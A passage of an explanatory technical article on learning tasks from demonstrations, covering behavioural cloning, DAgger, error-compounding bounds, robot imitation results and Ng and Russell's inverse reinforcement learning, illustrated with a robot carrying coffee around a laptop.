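# Learning goals from demonstrations: inverse reinforcement learning, and rewards, trajectories and direct statements as ways to specify a task

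## Demonstrations, rewards and goals: the basic terms

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a machine learns a task from recordings of someone doing it. The better-known alternative is reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a numerical score, the reward, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that scores well. Writing the reward is often the hard part. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even pushing a peg into a hole requires a non-trivial reward if the robot works from camera pixels, and that rewards for most real tasks are far harder to write. Driving is a standard example, which Abbeel and Ng (2004) chose in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* because drivers trade off many things at once and can hardly say how much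 weight they give each one.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain recorded behaviour, which is only one way to use a recording. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for it.

A small household task illustrates the terms. A person carries a cup of coffee from the kitchen counter to the far end of a table. An open laptop lies at the near end, on the straight path, so the person takes the cup round it. Roboticists often use this scene. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person teaches a robot arm to keep a cup away from a laptop so that nothing spills on it.

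### The task as a Markov decision process

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which starts from a set of *states*. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as where the mug is, how far it tilts and where the laptop lies. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm delivered a coffee mug past a laptop, and the state was a list of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the robot's hand, the table, the laptop and a person.

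An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as moving the cup to the left. The *dynamics*, p(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. For example, the cup usually just moves left, but sometimes coffee spills. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next.

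A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone produced by doing the task and that serves as an example. What a demonstration contains depends on how it was recorded. If a person guides the robot's arm by hand, the recording contains positions that the arm can reach, while a film of the person carrying the cup in their own hand contains no motor commands.

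The *reward function*, R(s, a), attaches a number to each state and action: say −1 for every step before the cup arrives, and a further −5 for a step directly over the laptop. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The *return* of a trajectory is the discounted sum

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, while rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones when γ is near 1. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, as long as the rewards are bounded (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

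The *value* of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the average return from that state onwards when the policy picks the actions. It satisfies a recursion called the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for such a policy when R is known, while IRL tries to infer R from demonstrations.

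The designer chooses what the state includes. If it includes the laptop's position, then a kitchen with the laptop somewhere else is another state of the same task, and a policy or a reward can, at least in principle, respond to the change. If the designer leaves the position out, the model treats the laptop as fixed where it was when the demonstration was recorded.

### Four uses of one recording

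An agent needs a *goal specification*, which is whatever defines doing the task well. The recording of the cup can contribute to one in several ways, or not at all. The results may look similar in an unchanged kitchen, so suppose that someone has since moved the laptop to the left, onto the path the cup took.

A designer can copy the demonstrator's actions with behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. If the laptop is then moved, the robot will probably repeat the old detour and carry the coffee over the keyboard. It certainly will if the state leaves out the laptop's position.

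Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the same recording as evidence about a reward, perhaps "keep liquid away from electronics". If the laptop is moved, a robot that plans with this reward finds a new path around it.

The path itself can also be the goal. The recording then becomes a reference trajectory, and success means staying close to it. If the robot follows the recorded path exactly, it succeeds by this measure, even though it carries the cup straight over the laptop.

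Finally, the designer can ignore the recording and write the goal down, either as a reward or in words, such as "bring the coffee to the far end of the table, and keep it away from electronics." The robot then goes around the laptop wherever it is, but it may also swing a hot cup past somebody's face if the designer did not think to rule that out.

The standard argument for inferring the reward instead of copying the policy is that a learned reward can carry over to new situations. Bobu and colleagues write that a copied policy captures a correlation between situations and actions but not the reason for the behaviour, so it works only in situations like those of its training. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a driver crossing a city. A robot that copies the driver's turns has no guidance at a junction the driver never visited, but a robot that has learned a preference for fast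 roads with few stop signs can still choose a route.

The argument assumes that the robot has inferred the right reward, but a single recording fits many rewards. Bobu and colleagues mention that the person may just like curved paths, and Hwang and colleagues add that the person may want the cup to stay close to someone nearby. A robot that has inferred a preference for curves could carry the cup along a curve over the keyboard. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe the opposite problem in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. A demonstrator who is focused on keeping the cup upright passes the laptop at varying distances, and the recordings don't show whether the distance was unimportant or the demonstrator was attending to something else.

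Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, ran a test close to the moved-laptop one. They taught models with short recordings that begin with the robot's hand over the laptop and lead it away. When the laptop was the only thing to avoid in the scene, every model they tried learned to assign a high cost to the area around it. Then they put a cup, which the robot did not need to avoid, next to the laptop, and moved the laptop before the test. All the models taught by arm movements assigned the cost to the area near where the laptop and cup had first stood, rather than to the laptop itself. When the teaching consisted of moving the laptop while the robot's path stayed fixed, one model came close to the true cost.

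The researchers made the recordings themselves, as short lessons about one feature rather than demonstrations of a whole task, so the experiment does not measure how often IRL fails. It does show that a learned reward can be tied to a place as firmly as a copied action can.

### Feature expectations and the occupancy measure

To compare a robot's behaviour with a person's, we need a way to add up what each path contains. Many IRL methods use *features*, which are measured properties of a state or action that somebody might care about. The reward is then a weighted sum of features, and learning the reward means learning the weights.

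Two features will do for the cup. *Nearness* is 1 directly over the laptop, 0.2 at the left or right edge of the table beside it, and 0 elsewhere. *Transit* is 1 until the cup is in its place and 0 from then on. With the laptop back where it was and γ at 0.9, the person's path looks like this:

| Step | Position of the cup | Action | Discount | Nearness | Transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Counter | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
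| 1 | Left edge of the table | Forward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | Far left corner | Right | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |

After that the cup is in place and both features are 0.

The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature, averaged over runs if runs vary by chance. Here nearness comes to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and transit to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The straight route, over the laptop, is one step shorter, with a nearness of 0.9 and a transit of 1.9.

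The return is the sum of the totals, each multiplied by its weight. With a weight of −5 on nearness and −1 on transit, the detour is better, earning −3.61 against −6.4 for the straight route. With −1 on both, the detour earns −2.89 and the straight route −2.8, so a robot with these weights goes over the laptop. If the transit weight stays at −1, the two routes tie at a nearness weight of −1.125. If the person who took the detour chose the better of these two routes, a learner can infer from the recording that the laptop matters at least that much, but not whether the nearness weight is −2 or −2,000.

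The *occupancy measure* keeps more detail by listing how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state. For the recorded path, the entries are 1 for going left at the counter, 0.9 for going forward at the left edge and 0.81 for going right at the far corner, with 0 for every other pair until the cup arrives. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the return as the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward, which means multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action and adding the results. With the weights −5 and −1, the three rewards are −1, −2 and −1, and the sum is −3.61 again.

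The occupancy measure gives the return for any reward. Feature expectations give it only for rewards built from the chosen features, and they can miss obvious differences. For example, the recorded detour round the left side of the laptop could be mirrored on the right, with the same nearness at the right edge. The mirrored detour would also have feature expectations of 0.18 and 2.71, but the two occupancy measures would have no non-zero entries in common until the cup arrives.

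Both quantities are averages over runs, so they may not show the path taken in any single run. Someone who goes left on half of all mornings and right on the other half has an occupancy of 0.45 at each edge of the table, although the cup never passes both edges on the same morning.

### Explaining a person and building an agent

IRL has had two purposes from the start. Ng and Russell wanted to use it to acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what reward a natural system, such as an animal or a person, is optimising. Papers often don't distinguish between these purposes, though success means something different for each.

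Rawat and Rust find that the division is between two disciplines. Economists have inferred rewards from behaviour since the 1980s, mainly to explain what people do and predict how they would respond to untried changes. For instance, Denmark had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data contained little about the effect of a lower tax. A team of economists therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to compute how the owners would buy and trade cars under other taxes. If the estimated preferences are wrong, such predictions can be wrong even when the model fits the old data perfectly.

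In machine learning, the aim is more often to build an agent that performs well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. For recommending routes, it matters little whether the parameters describe anything in a driver's mind.

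An agent can perform well without knowing the true reward. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm yields a policy nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. This approach is called apprenticeship learning. It works because, as in the cup example, a robot whose feature expectations equal the person's earns the same expected return under any weights, including the unknown true ones. Gammelli and colleagues give a bound for near matches. If the two lists of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and the weight vector has length at most 1, the expected returns differ by at most ε.

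An agent that matches a person's performance can explain very little about how that person behaves. Rawat and Rust cite racing agents trained on a lap-time reward that engineers had written. The agents were as fast as human drivers but handled the car in a fundamentally different way, so they failed as a theory of human driving.

The guarantee for the apprentice also has limits. It covers only the features that the designer included, and it compares the robot with the person only in the surroundings of the recording. Once somebody moves the laptop, the robot needs to know what the person *would* do in a kitchen where no one has recorded them. This is the same kind of question as the one about the Danish car tax. To perform well in the changed kitchen, the robot must have explained the person's behavior correctly, at least in the respects that the change makes relevant.

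Ng and Russell argued that a learner should extract the reward function, which they called "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" in a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They were comparing it with a policy. A recorded path or a plain sentence could also specify the task, and some of these work better than others when the laptop is moved. Which of them best specifies a task, and what must be true of the demonstrator, the features and the surroundings for it to do so?

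## Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behavioural cloning treats each moment of a recording as a training example that pairs a state s with the action a the demonstrator took there. It needs no reward or model of the dynamics, and the robot doesn't have to try out actions during training.

The learning algorithm picks the policy π with the smallest loss

L(π) = the average of ℓ(π, s, a) over all recorded pairs (s, a)

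where ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is. When the actions are separate choices, such as left, right and forward, ℓ can be 1 for a wrong action and 0 for the right one, which makes L the error rate. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, designers often use the squared difference. Another common choice is the log loss, −log π(a | s), which is small when the policy gives the demonstrated action a high probability. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses this loss too, with pieces of text as the actions.

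In the coffee-cup example, a policy that repeats the three recorded actions has an error rate of zero, no matter what it would do at the right edge of the table or with the cup halfway over the laptop. Its behavior in those states still matters, because the robot's actions determine which states it reaches, and one mistake can take it to a state the recording doesn't cover.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem in the late 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Pomerleau's paper *ALVINN* describes training the first version without a human demonstrator, on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train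 it on a person's driving instead, and warned that it would need examples of getting back to the middle of the road as well as of good driving.

The next version did learn from a person. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network with 960 inputs, one for each pixel of a 30-by-32 camera image, and only five hidden units. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it. The software created these examples by shifting every camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and adjusting the driver's steering to suit each new position.

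Long straight stretches caused another problem, because the network began to lose its ability to take bends. Pomerleau therefore kept a pool of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, mostly those the network already handled best. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in its training images. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour.

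In 14 of every 15 new training examples, the car was in a position the human driver had never been in, and Pomerleau worked out the correct steering partly from geometry. This works for keeping to a road, where it is easy to calculate how to steer back from a metre too far left. The right correction is much harder to specify for a hand that has half dropped a cup.

### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. Until its first mistake, the clone is in exactly those states, so on average the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε. After the mistake it may be somewhere with no recorded examples, where nothing limits its error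 rate. At worst it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, and there are at most T of those. Adding up T steps, each with a chance ε of losing up to T, gives

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

where J is the expected total cost.

With an error rate of 1 per cent and a task of 100 steps, a clone whose mistakes are independent completes 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, of its runs without a mistake. The bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the maximum possible cost of a run, so it guarantees nothing. If each mistake added cost only at the step where it happened, the extra cost would be 1.

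The bound is a little high here. If one mistake spoils that step and all later ones, the expected extra cost is about 37. For a task of 10 steps, the same calculation gives 0.53, so making the task ten times as long raises the expected extra cost about seventyfold.

In many tasks, mistakes are easier to recover from, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a smaller bound for them. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 3, the bound in the example falls from 100 to 3.

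In this second bound, however, ε is the error rate in the states that the *clone* visits. Keeping it low requires training examples from those states, and a recording of the expert may not include any.

### DAgger and learning from interventions

Ross and colleagues get the missing examples by letting the clone make its mistakes and then asking the expert about them. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this:

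1. The expert does the task, and the algorithm trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The new policy does the task itself, while the computer records every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

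In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions in step 2, because a poor policy may spend most of its time in places a better one would never reach.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest error rate that any single available policy could have had on all the states collected. More rounds won't help if no available policy can imitate the expert well across those states.

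In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated steering on a track that floats in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the clone had no example of what to do right next to one. Mario got stuck there under DAgger too, but the expert's choice of action in those positions was then added to the training data.

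Labeling thousands of states is easy for a planning program but much harder for a person. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, point out that DAgger requires labels for many states that neither the expert nor a good learner would ever enter. In driving, the expert also has to give steering commands without controlling the car or feeling their effects, which leads to late reactions and overcorrection.

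The person has less work to do if they only supervise and take over when necessary. Human-Gated DAgger works this way, and adds only the stretches under human control to the training data. Spencer and colleagues also use the rest of the drive, treating the car's behavior as good enough as long as the driver leaves it alone. When the driver takes over, their algorithm treats the state the car had reached as bad and the driver's next actions as a good way out of it. The algorithm learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, which is about one minute.

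The supervisor still has to pay attention, and if they react late, the start of a skid will count as approved. But an intervention, unlike a demonstration, shows that the supervisor judges one situation to be worse than another.

### Does cloning need this help?

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that the bound is correct but that cloning with the log loss can do much better than it suggests. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same state, they prove that

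J(expert) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. J is now the expected total reward, R the largest possible total, n the number of recorded trajectories and |Π| the number of policies that the algorithm chooses among.

The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. If a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the algorithm chooses among a million policies, 1,400 recordings are enough to bring the clone's success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's with 95 per cent confidence, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, the maximum total reward R grows with the length of the task, so the bound grows too, but only in proportion to that length.

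The proof uses the share of runs that contain a mistake instead of the error rate per step. An average error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps can mean that 63 per cent of runs contain a mistake, or that 1 per cent of runs are wrong from start to finish. In the second case the extra cost is at most 1, even if the clone never recovers. Foster and colleagues show that the log loss limits the share of runs containing *any* mistake, and errors can compound only in those runs.

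The result depends on several conditions:

- One of the available policies must match the expert exactly.
- The policy has to use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. With separate parameters for each step, |Π| grows so fast with the length of the task that the quadratic cost comes back.
- The expert has to be consistent. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length.

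Under the first two conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can beat log-loss cloning on every problem, even when mistakes are easy to undo. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help on particular problems, and construct some where it does. In one of these problems, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but any error is easy to correct on the next move, so a learner that can ask for corrections needs far fewer examples.

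The argument is hard to apply to robots, because their actions are usually continuous. A robot arm trained by cloning is almost never in exactly the right position, so every run contains deviations, and success depends on whether they grow. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that they can grow exponentially. For example, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre that grows by 10 per cent per step reaches about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

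This can happen even in a system where disturbances die away if the robot does nothing. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert, and assumes too little data to tell which one the robot is in. A smooth, deterministic policy that copies the recorded actions well destabilises one of them. In a simulation of a system like this, random control signals eventually did better than every learned policy. The proof applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further trials.

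This is a worst case, though. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and found that the clone did no worse relative to its expert on longer runs. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse two remedies that roboticists already used. In action chunking, the policy predicts a sequence of actions and carries them out without checking the state in between, which gives its errors fewer chances to compound. This provably prevents exponential growth in error if the system is stable without feedback from the policy, as when a low-level controller holds the arm at each commanded position.

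For less stable systems, one method adds random noise to the expert's actions during recording. The expert then has to correct small deviations constantly, so the recording includes examples of how to recover from them. ALVINN's shifted images served the same purpose, but in this method the expert makes the corrections. The noise has to be small enough for the expert to recover from it, and even small noise may be too dangerous in tasks such as surgery.

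### What cloned robots can do

Most robots that learn to handle objects today start with some form of cloning. A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Developers first train it on recordings from many robots. It still does poorly on an unfamiliar robot until someone fine-tunes it on demonstrations from the place where it will work, according to *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026).

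Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested how many demonstrations four popular policies need to learn a task by copying. The policies controlled a robot arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, and the task was to put a green ball in a basket within 30 seconds while ignoring two red balls. SmolVLA and π0.5 are vision-language-action models with earlier training on other robots' data. ACT and Diffusion Policy had no such training. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

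| Demonstrations | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Earlier training helped π0.5 a great deal when demonstrations were scarce, but gave it no measurable advantage from 100 demonstrations onwards. Most cells in the table are based on 40 attempts, so gaps of less than about 25 points may be due to chance. Cowling also kept the number of training steps fixed, so the models with more demonstrations went over each one fewer times. Too little training could therefore explain why the results level off on the right-hand side of the table.

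All four policies use action chunking. An average demonstration lasted 514 video frames, and ACT carried out 100 actions before it used new camera images, so it made five or six decisions in that time. A cloned policy that chose a new action at every frame would have made more than 500.

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper on empty air. With 25 or 50 it generally reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it reached the ball in 59 of 60 attempts. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in nearly every attempt. It lost its grip on the ball in about half of its 46 failures in those runs and knocked the ball away in another 12. π0.5 did much worse when Cowling fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, succeeding in 4 of 110 attempts, compared with 130 of 200 with the recipe in the table.

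The demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet started, so staying still at the start was correct by the standard of the cloning loss. Diffusion Policy learned to copy the wait and failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the idle seconds from the recordings, it failed to start in 15 of 150 (the table uses this version). SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, froze in 94 of 200 attempts. ACT and π0.5 never froze on the same data, so the pause doesn't always cause freezing.

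### Reinforcement learning after cloning

A clone also tends to inherit the limits of its demonstrator, which *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) calls the "imitation ceiling". Many laboratories now clone first and then improve the policy by reinforcement learning. Cloning gives the robot a reasonable starting point, which matters because large-scale random trial and error is generally impractical on real hardware (*Physical AI*, 2026). Trials are slow, someone has to reset the scene after each one, and the equipment wears out.

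The gains can be large. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) trains a second policy to correct the clone's actions, and reports an average success rate above 95 per cent after an hour and a half of practice on real robots. The company Physical Intelligence used the robot's own attempts and expert corrections to train *π∗0.6* (2025). The robot more than doubled the number of jobs it completed per hour on its hardest laundry task and on making espresso.

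The second stage, reinforcement learning, can also make a robot unlearn what it copied in the first. Reinforcement learning relies on estimates of how good each action is, and Zhang, Lou and colleagues found that this unlearning can happen when early estimates are unstable. They first calibrate the estimates on the cloned policy's own runs, and report a gain of 79 percentage points in success rate. Reinforcement learning may not need to change much of the network, since *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) gets results comparable to full fine-tuning by updating one block.

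All of this needs a signal that the demonstrations didn't contain. Someone has to tell the robot which attempts went well, or build a system that does. *Physical AI* describes one system, HIL-SERL, that trains a separate classifier to provide the reward, and another that uses a vision-language model to estimate progress on the task.

The loss used in cloning only compares the robot's action with the demonstrator's. Suppose the demonstrator carried coffee round a laptop on a table, and someone then removes the laptop. The straight route is now both shorter and safe, but the 0–1 loss would penalize a clone for taking it as much as for pouring the coffee on the floor. With DAgger, the robot could ask the person what they would do now, but it would only get one more action to copy. To work out for itself that the straight route is better, the robot needs some idea of what the person was trying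 to achieve by going round.

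## Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning

Inferring a goal from behaviour is an older problem than robot learning. Control engineers began studying it in the 1960s and economists in the 1980s.

### Earlier versions of the problem

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman (1964) posed the problem as finding every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. A control law is a policy, such as a rule that sets a motor's current from its speed, and a performance index is a cost, or a reward with the sign reversed. Kalman solved the problem for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. A law that keeps the system stable is optimal for some such cost exactly when its "return difference" has a size of at least one at every frequency. An engineer finds the return difference by cutting the feedback loop, feeding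 in a signal and subtracting the signal that comes back. Some laws that keep a system stable are therefore not optimal for any cost of this kind.

Control engineers later used the inverse problem for design. For nonlinear systems with more than a few states, finding the best control law for a given cost function is practically impossible. *A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) describes how to get round this by constructing a family of control laws and showing that they minimise some sensible cost function nobody had specified beforehand.

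In 1987 the economist John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of single choices to sequences, in which today's decision changes tomorrow's options. As Rawat and Rust explain, the best action in a state is generally unique, so two people in the same state should do the same thing, but in real data they often don't. Rust assumed that people also know things the observer can't see. For example, one of them may have noticed that the floor on the left of the table is wet. The model represents this private knowledge by adding a random term to the reward of each action. With a convenient distribution for this term, there is a formula for the probability of every action, and the economist looks for the reward that makes the recorded choices most probable.

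Stuart Russell's three-page paper *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998) brought the question to machine learning. One motive was that nobody can observe an animal's reward function directly. A foraging bee, for example, may be trading nectar against flying time and danger. A biologist can list those factors but doesn't know how much weight the bee gives each, and the bee's flights are evidence about those weights. The paper's references include studies of how bees forage and why horses change from a trot to a gallop, along with papers by Rust and the economist Thomas Sargent.

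### The theorem

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with the easiest version of the problem. The number of states is finite, and the learner knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the expert's whole policy, which is optimal. The only unknown is the reward, which depends on the state alone and is therefore a list R of N numbers, one for each state.

Some notation keeps the result short. Number the actions separately in each state, so that the expert's choice is always a₁. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a. The derivation, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, set out in full, then takes three steps:

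1. By the Bellman equation, the value of the expert's policy is V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below 1.
2. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads to a next state that is better on average. In symbols, P_a₁V ≥ P_aV for every other action a. The immediate reward drops out, because it is the same whatever the agent does.
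3. Substituting the first line into the second gives the theorem.

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁

The inequality has to hold in every row. With k actions, there are N(k − 1) conditions. A five-by-five grid with four actions, for example, gives 75 conditions on 25 unknown rewards. A reward function makes the expert's policy optimal if and only if it meets all of them.

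The inverse matrix equals I + γP_a₁ + γ²P_a₁² + …, so each row lists the discounted number of visits the expert will make to every state from a given start. This is the occupancy measure summed over actions. Each condition therefore requires that the expert's usual behavior bring at least as much discounted reward as taking a single different action and then continuing as usual.

### Two rooms

In a house with two rooms, A and B, a person can either stay or switch rooms, and both actions always work. The discount factor is 0.9. A person who starts in A goes to B and stays there, and one who starts in B also stays there.

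The expert's action leads to B from either room, and the other action leads to A. The rows of the inverse matrix come to (1, 9) and (0, 10). Someone who starts in A spends one step there and then a discounted nine in B, while someone who starts in B spends a discounted ten there. The values are V(A) = R(A) + 9R(B) and V(B) = 10R(B). Both conditions say that V(B) must be at least V(A), which reduces to

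R(B) ≥ R(A)

Nothing else follows from the person's behaviour. The rewards (0, 1), (0.99, 1) and (−50, −3), with A first, all fit.

The theorem can also show that the state description is missing something. Suppose the person walks back and forth between the rooms forever. The condition for A is now V(B) ≥ V(A), and the condition for B is V(A) ≥ V(B). Both hold only if R(A) = R(B), so a preference for one room can't explain the pacing. If the person is carrying boxes from A to B, the state has to include whether their hands are full for a reward to explain why they pace.

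### Degeneracy and the linear programme

A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, makes all policies equally good, so it satisfies every condition in every problem. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy. Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one rules out a reward of zero, but Vaidyanath's review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero.

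Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences of their own. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next-best action by as much as possible, added up over all states. They also wanted small rewards, preferably zero in most states, on the ground that these are simpler. Together this gives the problem

maximise Σ_s min_{a ≠ a₁} [(P_a₁(s) − P_a(s))(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R] − λ‖R‖₁

where P_a(s) is the row of P_a for state s. R also has to satisfy the theorem's conditions, and no reward may exceed a chosen limit R_max in size. Without the limit, doubling R would double the margin for ever. The penalty ‖R‖₁, called the L1 norm, is the sum of the sizes of all the rewards, and the designer sets its weight λ. The whole thing can be rewritten as a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

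In the two-room house with R_max = 1, the programme maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

Raising R(B) from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the objective but incurs a penalty of λ, and so does lowering R(A) from 0 to −1. The solution is therefore R(A) = −1 and R(B) = 1 if λ is below 2, and zero for both if λ is above 2. The person's true reward doesn't affect this result as long as they still go to B and stay there, so someone who only slightly prefers B and someone who hates A are assigned the same rewards.

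A third room shows what the penalty is for. Let C be another room, let the person be able to walk from any room to any other, and let them always go to B. The programme now has three possible answers:

| λ | R(A) | R(B) | R(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row gives the simplest explanation that isn't empty, which is that B is good and nothing else matters. Ng and Russell expected the rewards to drop suddenly to zero like this in general, and Vaidyanath takes the best λ to be just below the critical value where they do. Zhu and colleagues derive a formula for the critical value, which gives 2 for the two-room house and 3 for the three-room house. In practice they find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

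Their own test used a 16 by 16 grid with five actions, in which every move had a 10 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The programme took 1.65 seconds when given the optimal policy. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the true one, where 1 is a perfect match up to scale and a random reward scores about 0. The best action under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94 per cent of squares. Since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal in every square, the other 6 per cent are presumably ties between equally good actions.

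All this assumes that the learner knows the dynamics. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens when it has to estimate them from data, since a reward that explains the expert under slightly wrong dynamics may fail under the right ones. They dropped λ and looked for the smallest reward that gives the expert's action a fixed margin in every state, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere. They proved that this works with enough data, provided that some reward makes the expert's action strictly best in every state. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. It also grows as the expert's advantage over the alternatives shrinks, and becomes infinite when another action is equally good.

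### Large state spaces and recorded trajectories

A list with one reward per state is useless if the states are the positions and speeds of a car. The second of the three algorithms writes the reward as a weighted sum of features instead,

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

and looks for the weights α. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum too, with the same weights, so the conditions stay linear. There are now infinitely many, one for every state and alternative action, and the algorithm checks only a large sample of states. Another difficulty is that no combination of the chosen features may make the expert optimal. The algorithm therefore lets a reward break the conditions at a price. A shortfall in one state counts twice as much as an equal surplus in another.

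The third algorithm drops the assumption that the learner has the expert's policy, and works from recorded trajectories. It needs a simulator and a method of finding the best policy for any given reward. It goes as follows:

1. Average the discounted total of each feature over the expert's trajectories, and do the same for a policy picked at random.
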